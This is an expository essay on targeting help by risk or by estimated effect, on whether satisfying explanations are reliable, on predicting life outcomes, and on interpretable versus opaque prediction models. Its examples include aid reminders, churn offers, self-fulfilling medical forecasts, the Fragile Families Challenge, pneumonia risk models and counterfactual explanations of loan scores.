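The last assumption often fails in ordinary records. A judge may release one defendant and detain another because of behaviour in court that nobody recorded. Comparing their outcomes would then be misleading, as it was for pupils with and without private tutors. A randomised experiment solves this problem and gives everyone a chance of each treatment. However, one person's treatment can still affect another's outcome, as when a tutored student wins a scholarship that would have gone to someone else.

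### Reminding students to apply for aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two rules using an experiment at the City University of New York. US students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the June deadline for priority treatment. In 2017 the university and the organisation ideas42 randomly chose half of 25,167 community-college students to receive extra emails and texts reminding them to renew. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. In a larger experiment in 2018, reminders raised it from 38% to 50%.

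Suppose the university could have reminded only half the students in 2017. Many people would pick those least likely to renew on their own, since they seem to need the reminder most. The researchers instead used a method called a causal forest to choose students by the reminder's effect on them. It repeatedly divides students into groups by characteristics such as age and grades, choosing divisions that make the effect differ as much as possible between groups. To estimate the effect for a new student, it takes the students who most often land in the same group and compares those who got reminders with those who didn't.

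The researchers evaluated these targeted campaigns without running them. Reminders had been assigned at random, so they could look at the students each rule would have chosen and compare those who had received reminders with those who hadn't. They never tested a rule on a student whose result had been used to build it.

| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
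|---|---|
| Those least likely to renew on their own | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effect according to the causal forest | About 68% |
| Those with the largest effect according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Risk targeting therefore did worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think this is probably because a text message has a weak effect, enough to persuade a student who is close to applying but not one who is far from it. Students who had dropped out by the time of the reminders also responded less, which makes sense because fewer of them would need aid for the following year.

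The simpler model in the last row combines a forecast of each student's chance of renewing without a reminder with an estimate of the reminder's effect, which it assumes multiplies everyone's odds of renewing by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 1.35. A student with a 50% chance rises to about 57%, while one with a 5% chance rises only to 6.6% and one with a 95% chance to 96.2%, so the university would first remind students with middling chances. The uncertainty ranges for this model (67–84%) and the causal forest (60–77%) overlap, but the simpler model did better with both sets of student information that the researchers tried.

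In this case the university didn't have much to lose by choosing the wrong rule. Reminders are cheap, and the researchers found no sign that reminders put anyone off applying, so the university could have sent them to everybody. The choice of rule would matter more if the help were an hour with an adviser.

The causal forest's estimates aren't an explanation. The researchers could list the characteristics the forest used most often, including age, grades and credits taken, but the list doesn't show whether older students respond more or less, or why. Effect targeting requires knowing what an action does, and a complicated statistical model can supply some of that knowledge even if nobody understands why the action has that effect.

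### Customers who were about to leave

Companies that sell subscriptions often forecast which customers are about to leave and send them an offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) reports two field experiments that tested whether those customers are the right ones to target. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, 2023). Ascarza used the results to estimate which kinds of customer responded to each offer.

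Targeting customers by their expected response rather than their risk of leaving cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

An offer can also backfire on average. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports an experiment in which a company encouraged some of its customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those it had not encouraged. A message about the contract may remind people that they can cancel it. The company needed an experiment to learn that its encouragement made customers more likely to leave, however well it could forecast who would go.

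The customers whose behaviour an offer changes most are not always the most profitable ones to target. A company might spend $50 to keep a customer who brings in $20, when a smaller change in the behaviour of a big spender would have earned far more than it cost. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* proposes ranking customers by the profit an offer is expected to add after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns run this way earned significantly more than those based on competing models.

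### Warning systems in schools and job centres

Wisconsin uses a Dropout Early Warning System to tell schools which pupils are at risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues evaluated it in 2023, and according to Liu and colleagues, the results suggested that it had a weak effect on pupils' success or none. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on reminders and retention offers. If the system did have little effect, the reason may be that the schools' usual help couldn't reach the pupils it flagged, that the schools had little extra help to give, or that teachers already knew who was struggling.

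Liu and colleagues contrast it with an advising programme at Georgia State University that used students' data to guide its advisers. A six-year randomised trial found that the programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it can't show how much the forecasts contributed, but it does suggest that a forecast is more useful when it comes with effective help.

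Unemployment offices in the United States have had a similar problem. A programme called Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services forecasts how long each new claimant will need benefits and requires those with the longest forecasts to attend training and job-search sessions. In 2003 Black and colleagues studied a version that gave claimants a score from 1 to 20. Its forecasts were better than those other states had used, partly because it drew on more information. But Liu and colleagues report that claimants' expected time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. On that evidence, ranking claimants by risk is not much better than choosing at random for finding the people the services will help.

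### When a forecast makes itself come true

Acting on an accurate forecast can send help to the wrong people and, worse, can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose doctors have always given a certain treatment to all patients with a disease. Of every 100 patients with a certain blood marker, 30 survive for two years, compared with 70 of every 100 without it. A hospital builds a model that forecasts survival from the marker, and its forecasts of 30% and 70% are correct. Because the treatment is unpleasant, the hospital decides to stop giving it to patients whose chance of survival is below 50%.

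But the treatment helped those patients most. Without it, only 10 in 100 patients with the marker survive. Patients without the marker gain much less, since 65 in 100 would survive untreated. The hospital now checks how well the model separates survivors from the rest, using a measure of correct ranking called the AUC. The same measure made the Twitter forecasts look better than they were.

| | Survivors per 100 with the marker | Survivors per 100 without it | AUC |
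|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is treated | 30 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Patients with the marker are not treated | 10 | 70 | 0.81 |

Twenty more patients with the marker have died, yet by this measure the model looks better than before. A careful auditor would notice that survival among patients with the marker is now below the forecast of 30%. But if the hospital then updates the model with the new data, it will correctly forecast 10%, and the gap between forecast and actual survival that showed the mistake will disappear.

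In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed this kind of case mathematically and concluded that models that forecast patients' outcomes can cause this harm when doctors use them to make decisions. They want hospitals to pay less attention to how well a model predicts, and more to how it changes treatment and what then happens to patients. Their deliberately simple analysis assumes that doctors use a fixed cut-off to decide whom to treat, and that they treated all patients alike before the model arrived. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in real hospitals.

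The hospital mistakenly used a forecast of survival with treatment as a measure of the treatment's benefit. Records of people who have already had help can also hide how much they needed it. If doctors give one group of pneumonia patients more intensive care, for example, that group may look safer than it would be without the care. Liu and colleagues note that agencies commonly build models from all their past records, without separating people who received help from people who didn't. Forecasts from these models may go wrong when the help people receive changes, much as Lucas's inflation forecast did when the government changed its policy. If a court starts sending defendants reminders or offering them services, its old model may overestimate how many will miss their hearings.

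Accuracy can also mislead when people use a forecast to prevent the outcome it predicts. If a school gives effective help to every pupil its model marks as likely to drop out, most of those pupils will stay, and the model will appear to have been wrong about them.

### When a risk score ranks people better

Ranking people by the right quantity can still work badly if that quantity is measured poorly, and effects are harder to measure than risks. Athey and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Fernández-Loría and Provost, who showed that ranking people by forecast outcome can work better than ranking them by estimated effect when the effect estimates are noisy.

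Suppose a programme lowers the chance of failure by 10 percentage points for one group and 6 for another. The agency doesn't know this, so it runs an experiment with 400 people from each group and gives the programme to half of each group's participants. If failure rates are near 50%, each estimated effect has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 7 points, while the true difference is only 4. The experiment will therefore show a larger effect for the wrong group about 29% of the time. With ten times as many people, this would happen only about 4% of the time.

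If the group with more to gain is also the one at higher risk, an agency with plenty of old records could rank people by risk and get the order right almost every time. Ranking by risk accepts some bias in return for lower variance, the same tradeoff that can make a less true model predict better.

It is hard to know in advance whether an intervention will help people at higher risk more or less than others. In New York, ranking students from least to most likely to renew was worse than choosing them at random, while the reverse order did about as well as the causal forest or better when the university could remind a large share of students. Athey and colleagues note that either order might have seemed sensible beforehand, and that they learned which one worked only from the experiment. A single experiment can establish the direction, and decision-makers can then rank people largely by ordinary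 forecasts.

They also ran simulations to find out when each method does best. The simpler model did better than the causal forest when the reminder's effect varied only a little more than a student's chance of renewing would suggest, but worse when they made effects vary three times as much. Halving the number of students made the causal forest do comparatively worse where effects varied little. An agency that can experiment on tens of thousands of people, with a programme that helps some far more than others, has good reason to estimate effects directly. A small charity may do better with a forecast and a sound guess about who benefits.

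People also have to follow the ranking. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which some caseworkers could see which employment programme was expected to help each jobseeker most. Most of the caseworkers ignored the recommendations.

### Helping the worst-off first

Some people would defend risk targeting even where it prevents fewer bad outcomes, because they think the people in the worst position have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more from it. US housing policy has followed this principle. In 2013 the federal housing department required cities to put the most vulnerable homeless people first, and many cities adopted a questionnaire meant to measure vulnerability. The principle depends on measuring need well. Later evaluations suggested that the questionnaire missed some people's vulnerability, and the organisation that created it announced that cities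 should stop using it.

Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for putting the worst-off first, but argue that officials should state and defend those reasons instead of presenting risk targeting as the efficient choice. In the college example, officials who give the places to group A would have to defend the view that preventing one failure there is worth as much as preventing ten in group B. A person could believe this, perhaps because failing does far more damage to students in A, but few would guess that the policy implied it.

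Priority for the worst-off can also be a reason to change the kind of help offered. The tutoring hardly works for group A, so giving those students all the places would respect their claim to help but benefit few of them. A college that cared most about them might do better to find out why the tutoring fails, which is a question about causes.

Effect targeting has its own fairness problem, because some groups may gain less from help for unjust reasons. Liu and colleagues analysed data from Cook County, Illinois, where supervised release means electronic monitoring. They estimated that monitoring reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants, and more on average among non-Hispanic white defendants than among Black and Hispanic defendants. A court that ranked defendants purely by effect would therefore tend to put white defendants first. This would help those who would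 otherwise have been jailed but burden those who would otherwise have gone free. The estimates are too uncertain to support a policy, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that neither rule is neutral between groups.

### Better targeting or more places

An agency with some money to spare could buy better forecasts, run an experiment to measure effects, or help more people. Liu and colleagues point out that agencies often use predictive models to ration help when they might achieve more by expanding it. The college can work out how many failures it would prevent with more tutoring places:

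| | 100 places | 150 places | 200 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk targeting | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Effect targeting | 20 | 21 | 22 |

If the college uses risk targeting, 50 extra places would prevent ten more failures, because they would all go to group B. If an experiment led it to switch to effect targeting, the places it already has would prevent 18 more failures than they do now. After the switch, 50 extra places would prevent only one more failure, so the college would do better to spend the money on a different kind of help for group A.

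These figures come from an extreme case, in which one group gains ten times as much as the other. If both groups gained about the same, the college would learn little of use from an experiment and should buy more places. With 200 places, it could tutor every student and would not need to rank them. A more elaborate forecast may not be worth much either. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which simple predictions, some based only on a person's neighbourhood or school district, forecast social outcomes almost as well as complex models, and simple predictions cost much less to produce and maintain.

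## Whether explanations that satisfy people are reliable

A college that asks why its tutoring fails some students will probably stop asking once it finds an answer that makes sense. Stopping there is safe only if explanations that make sense tend to be true, and the explanation is useful only if people who know the causes make better choices. Psychologists have tested both assumptions in experiments. Social scientists have tested whether decades of research into what shapes people's lives can be used to predict how a particular person's life will go.

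### How well people know what they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work. For four of the items, they next wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

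The second ratings were lower, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants overestimated their knowledge less when the researchers asked about facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that the drop was not just the effect of taking a hard test. The illusion seems to be strongest for knowledge of causes, which the case for explanation relies on. Researchers have since reported it in experts as well as novices, and in children. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied children from kindergarten upwards.

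People may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Someone who does up a zip every morning may feel they understand it until they have to describe what the slider does to the teeth. This confusion hardly matters for getting dressed, but it would matter to someone who had to mend the zip, or to an official who had to redesign a benefits system and knew only how to run it.

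In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil described ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but added that professional scientists may not be so different. He argued that science works anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. A shallow explanation may then be good enough for someone who knows when to ask an expert, though the illusion of understanding makes it harder to know when. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people also mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge, and predicts that the illusion will grow as such sources become easier to use.

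### Explaining what has already happened

People usually explain an event after they know how it turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much this knowledge can affect their judgement. His participants read about an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them nothing about how it ended, and told each of the other groups that a different one of four outcomes had happened. People who had been given an outcome judged it more likely, based on the facts in the passage, than people who had been told nothing. This effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, persisted even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

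Everyone had read the same facts about the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, but people found a side's victory more likely when they thought that side had won. An explanation can therefore seem convincing partly because people already know the outcome, which supports Watts's complaint that common sense can explain almost anything once it has happened.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that the feeling of understanding often doesn't match real understanding, and that we should take seriously the possibility that this happens in science too. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, accepts that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends two ways to find the gaps. One is preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before they see the results, so that they can't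 later believe they expected whatever they found. The other is to write the explanation as a formal model, which exposes missing steps much as writing out how a zip works does.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

The zip experiments tested how people rate their own knowledge, and in 2008 Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested how people judge explanations given by others. Their participants read about findings in psychology, such as the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two things shown in quick succession. Each finding came with a good or a bad explanation. The good ones gave a mechanism, while the bad ones only restated the finding, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Half of each kind also included a statement about the brain that added nothing to the argument. For instance, a bad explanation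 might be that people miss the second item because they cannot detect it, with the added statement that scans show activity in the frontal lobes when this happens.

In the first experiment, 81 people with no training in neuroscience found bad explanations more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant material about the brain. This material made no difference to how satisfying they found good explanations. They preferred good explanations to bad ones overall, so their satisfaction was some guide to quality, but a few words about the brain could keep them from noticing that an explanation was circular.

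Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that Weisberg and colleagues found it again among students on an introductory neuroscience course, and that in later work neither jargon nor the explanations' extra length accounted for it. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote that other attempts to replicate this effect, and a similar one involving brain images, had mostly failed. They suspected that people credit neuroscience selectively. In their two experiments, participants read a newspaper article about a brain study and judged the study sound when its result agreed with their existing beliefs, but criticised the same study when its result contradicted them.

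How strongly neuroscience sways people is therefore uncertain, but on either account something other than an explanation's quality affects how good it seems. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other such influences. People tend to prefer explanations that are longer, that give a natural phenomenon a purpose, or that add an empty label for the thing they are supposed to explain.

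### When true causes lead to worse choices

Even a true explanation may mislead people. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose better when given causal information.

In the first of four online experiments, 1,718 Americans chose one piece of advice for Jane, a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight: walk for half an hour every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change among the options. A third of the participants saw only the question, a third also read a summary of what affects body weight, based on current health guidance, and the rest saw the same information as a diagram with arrows. Of those who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the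 text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram.

The share who wrongly chose the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5% with either kind of information, and the diagram also raised the share who wrongly told Jane to avoid her friends from 0.9% to 4.4%. The diagram showed both exercise and social life as influences on weight. Participants may have concluded that an option would work because it was connected to a real cause, without considering how much difference it would make. One short walk a week, for example, was less exercise than the amount recommended in the diagram.

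Participants were no better at judging whether the diagram had helped them. Those who said it had helped answered correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 86.5% for those who said it had not affected their answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues thought that causal information might be harmful only where people already had beliefs, so they asked about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and wants to control it without insulin while still seeing his friends at a fast-food restaurant. People without diabetes did much better on this question with a diagram. The table shows the share of correct answers in this and the other experiments. The first four rows compare no extra information with a diagram, and the last two compare it with a diagram or text.

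| Decision | Who answered | Without causal information | With causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | Everyone | 89% | 80% |
| Avoiding weight gain, repeated | Everyone | 89% | 77% |
| Managing diabetes | People without diabetes | 70% | 87% |
| Managing diabetes, repeated | People without diabetes | 67% | 87% |
| Making retirement savings safer | Everyone | 70% | 58% |
| Lowering the risk of diabetes | People without diabetes | 69% | 66% |

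The experiment that repeated the first two questions also measured confidence. The diagram reduced the share of people who felt very confident from 83% to 70% on the weight question, but increased it from 42% to 69% among people without diabetes on the question about Bob. Here, confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. Among people without diabetes who saw the diagram, 94% of those who felt very confident answered correctly, compared with 71% of those who felt somewhat confident.

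Participants could use causal information when they had no prior knowledge to rely on. They correctly answered about 80% of questions about invented conveyor belts, robots and telepathic aliens. Zheng and colleagues concluded that people struggle to combine new information with what they already believe, so it helps in unfamiliar situations but can do harm in familiar ones.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than it may appear from the table. The second experiment had only 23 people with type 2 diabetes, and the fall in their accuracy from 62% to 50% could easily be chance. In the fourth experiment, everyone with type 2 diabetes answered correctly without causal information and only 42% did with it, but that group had just 19 people. People did worse on the retirement question with causal information whether or not they had experience of investing for retirement, and causal information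 had no clear benefit on the second diabetes question even for people without diabetes. With so few questions, the wording of each one may matter as much as people's familiarity with its subject.

The fourth experiment also compared what people thought they knew with what they actually knew. On personal finance, the two were unrelated. On diabetes, people who rated their knowledge highly did slightly worse on a short test.

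In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) followed up these results by asking 337 people to explain their choices. Each person answered four questions on health and finance, two of them from the earlier experiments. Accuracy was 61.6% with no extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Participants considered side effects, how hard a diet is to keep up, and their own tastes, rather than simply reading the answer off the diagram. With diagrams, people who relied only on the diagram did best. With text, those whose beliefs partly matched the information did worse than others, perhaps because they were trying to reconcile the two.

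Some choices the researchers scored as mistakes may have been reasonable. One participant chose exercise because they believed people take too much medicine, a preference that causal information can't show to be wrong. The choices were also hypothetical, and the analysis of people's reasons was exploratory.

A 2023 study by Samantha Kleinberg and Marsh, summarised in the later paper, had a more encouraging result. People facing choices such as buying a house did better when they saw only the causes relevant to the decision, and worse when they saw extra ones. Highlighting the relevant part of a complicated diagram worked about as well as showing that part alone. So it may be a mistake to give decision-makers everything known about the causes of an outcome. An adviser might help Jane more by telling her that diet will make the biggest difference.

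### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have spent careers studying causes, so they can claim to know more about them than the people in these experiments. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his co-authors published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of how well such knowledge predicts individual lives. It used a study that has followed thousands of families in 20 large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, and tested the children's cognitive development. By the time a child was nine, the records contained 12,942 pieces of information.

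The organisers gave teams these records and asked them to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), whether the household was struggling to afford basic needs, whether it had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for some families and had to predict those the organisers had held back for others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* puts the number of teams at 160. Some built their models from theory and earlier research, while others began with as many variables as they could.

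The organisers scored the entries by R² on held-out data, meaning cases the model had never seen. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than giving everyone the average from the training data. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best model for grades scored 0.19, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

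The organisers also compared the entries with a simple benchmark, a regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The best entries, which used thousands of variables and modern machine learning, predicted only slightly better.

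These scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, so anyone who forecast that no family would be evicted could expect to be right about 94% of the time. A forecast that gave every family a 6% risk would still score about 0.

### Poor theories, chance or missing facts

These results could mean that social scientists' theories are poor, since researchers who understood what shapes a childhood should have beaten a four-variable model by more than they did. The results could also mean that lives depend heavily on chance, or that the survey left out important facts.

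*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate these readings by splitting a forecast's expected squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people with identical records, and it corresponds to the noise in Shmueli's formula. Learning error is the squared error in estimating those people's average outcome, and it combines the bias and estimation variance in Shmueli's formula.

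Suppose half the children with a certain record end up with a grade average of 2.4 and half with 3.4, and a model forecasts 2.7 for all of them. The true average is 2.9, so the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04. Each child is 0.5 away from the average, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25. Correcting the model would remove only 0.04 of the total error of 0.29.

Irreducible error includes both chance and missing facts. Despite its name, it can fall if researchers collect more facts, because another survey question might distinguish the children who get 2.4 from those who get 3.4. Researchers with a poor theory may choose the wrong kind of model, which adds to learning error, or ask the wrong questions, which adds to irreducible error.

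To find out what the best model had missed, the researchers interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the model predicted. Bella's childhood had been happy, but after she turned nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle in class and later dropped out. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, who went to school online, but he reported 1.75, because in the term that counted he was working in the basement and often played video games there. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

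Other children's records lacked information the survey could have collected. Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, lower than the predicted 2.71.

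Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, since what mattered differed from child to child. Adding thousands of questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Even if experts could cut the 12,942 items to 1,000 and consider them only singly and in pairs, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children. Avoiding the extra learning error would take many more children or a theory good enough to show which questions to ignore, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone has such a theory.

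The interviews make chance and missing facts look important, but they have the weakness that Fischhoff identified, because the families already knew how things had turned out when they told their stories. As precautions, the researchers used lead interviewers who did not know the child's actual or predicted grades, and included some children whom the model had predicted well. But nobody can observe how Bella would have done if her father had lived. To find out how much such events matter in general, researchers would need to know how many children lost a parent and got roughly the grades the model predicted.

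More recent work suggests that missing facts matter a good deal for some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by British people born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. An essay may reveal things about a child that no tick-box question covers. But writing is a cognitive skill, so this is easier than predicting eviction from a family's history. The sample was also limited to one country and one birth year.

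Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts of life outcomes from surveys to remain poor in most cases. They make exceptions for outcomes that are easy to predict from their own past values and for forecasts over very short periods, such as a day. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture from a single task, and government records covering millions of people might prove it wrong.

### A real effect that barely improves prediction

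Social scientists' causal claims may be true even if the forecasts never improve. Suppose a school district uses a lottery to give mentors to 2,000 of its 4,000 pupils. Of those with a mentor, 300 drop out, compared with 400 of those without. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the district has good evidence that mentoring reduces dropping out. If it gave mentors to the other 2,000 pupils, it could expect about 100 fewer of them to drop out.

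Suppose someone uses this knowledge to predict which pupils will drop out. The best forecast is a 15% risk for each pupil with a mentor and 20% for each pupil without one. If these forecasts are exactly right, their R² on new pupils will be about 0.004, far below the scores that disappointed people in the Fragile Families Challenge. Anyone forced to give a yes-or-no forecast would still predict that every pupil will stay.

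Both results are correct because they concern different things. The lottery result is a difference between the averages of two large groups, in which the other influences on pupils' lives roughly cancel out. The accuracy of a forecast for one pupil depends on all of those influences, including deaths in the family and video games. Lundberg and colleagues likewise note that researchers can estimate group averages well even if individuals within each group vary a lot.

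A low score does count against bolder claims, such as the claim that family background at birth largely determines a child's grades. The best model scored 0.19 even though its data included that background. This doesn't count against the weaker claim that poverty lowers grades on average, which would need a different test, such as a lottery that gave some families more money.

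## What is lost when an opaque model supplies the forecast

Suppose a mother learns that a model has forecast poor grades for her son. She might ask why the model gave him that forecast, or why he is likely to get poor grades. These questions can have different answers. If the model lowers its forecast for children whose parents skipped a survey question, and she skipped it, that explains the forecast. But skipping the question doesn't cause poor grades, so this explanation doesn't tell her what might help him.

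People who build and study models often use "explanation" to mean only an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Rudin (2018) calls this usage misleading in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. People can see how an interpretable model works by reading it. They can't do this with an opaque model, so they also lose a way of noticing that a forecast depends on something harmful or irrelevant.

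### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known example comes from a project in the mid-1990s that used machine learning to forecast which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened:

1. The researchers trained several kinds of model on past patients' records. The most accurate were neural networks, which are opaque. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score.
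2. Another method produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.
3. This contradicted medical knowledge, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died.
4. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. A hospital that relied on them might have sent asthmatic patients home, where their risk was much higher.
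5. They decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression instead.

The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They worried more about patterns they hadn't found. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, and the networks had learned to predict a lower risk for them. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

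Testing the networks on more past patients would not have exposed the problem, because the forecasts of low risk for asthmatic patients were correct as long as these patients went to intensive care. The hospital needed to know how much admission would help each patient, which is also the basis for effect targeting.

### What people could see in a readable model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 pieces of information on each of 14,199 patients. They built a model that adds up a separate score for each piece of information:

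log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + scores for ten pairs, such as age and cancer

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 23%.

The asthma pattern appeared again. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently considered these normal and entered zero.

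People needed knowledge from outside the model to interpret the curves. Cancer raises the predicted risk and asthma lowers it, but the graphs don't show that the first effect is sensible and the second is dangerous. A doctor has to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and somebody then has to find out how hospitals treated patients with asthma. A reader who knew neither fact might accept both curves.

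Experts can also be misled. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, perhaps because it changes people's health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Both explanations are plausible, but as Watts warned, people can find a plausible story for almost any pattern. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that such details may be accidents of the data, and warn against reading the curves as evidence of causes, since a curve can change when researchers add or remove other information.

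A readable model lets doctors see the mistake and correct it, either by deleting the asthma score or by changing the score so that asthma raises the risk. Deciding how much asthma should raise the risk is harder, because the records probably include few asthmatic patients who stayed at home.

### Explaining an output afterwards

People who want reasons from an opaque model often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common type, feature attribution, divides the output among the inputs, usually by comparing it with a typical output. Another, counterfactual explanation, describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In an example from Rudin, a bank tells an applicant that she would have qualified for a loan if she had owed $1,000 less.

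An invented bank shows how both work. It scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40:

Score = income − 2 × debt + 15 if the applicant has a landline

In this town, people with landlines repay more often because they tend to have stable homes. Maya earns $44,000, owes $8,000 and has no landline, so she scores 44 − 16 = 28. The average applicant earns $40,000 and owes $6,000, and 60% of applicants have a landline, so the average score is 40 − 12 + 9 = 37.

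A feature attribution would explain the nine-point gap between Maya and the average. Her income adds four points, her debt takes away four, and her lack of a landline takes away nine. In more complicated models, the effect of one input may depend on the others. Shapley values, a popular method for handling this, add the inputs in every possible order and average the change each input makes.

Maya would learn from a counterfactual explanation what could have reversed the decision. The last column of the table gives her true chance of repaying, which the bank can't see.

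| Change | Score | Decision | Chance that Maya repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | Refuse | 80% |
| She installs a landline | 43 | Lend | 80% |
| Her sister pays off $6,000 of her debt | 40 | Lend | 88% |

Both explanations describe the formula perfectly. Maya's score is low mainly because she has no landline, and installing one is probably the cheapest way for her to get the loan, but it wouldn't make her any more likely to repay. Other applicants who received this explanation could game the formula the same way.

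Rudin thinks that when people can game a scoring system, it is probably badly designed, because improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That requires inputs that affect whether people repay. A formula can be easy to understand and still lack such inputs, as the landline formula does.

### When the explanation is wrong about the model

The explanations of Maya's score were exact because the formula was simple. Many post-hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it in place of the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives the wrong account of one case in ten, and a user may not know which cases those are.

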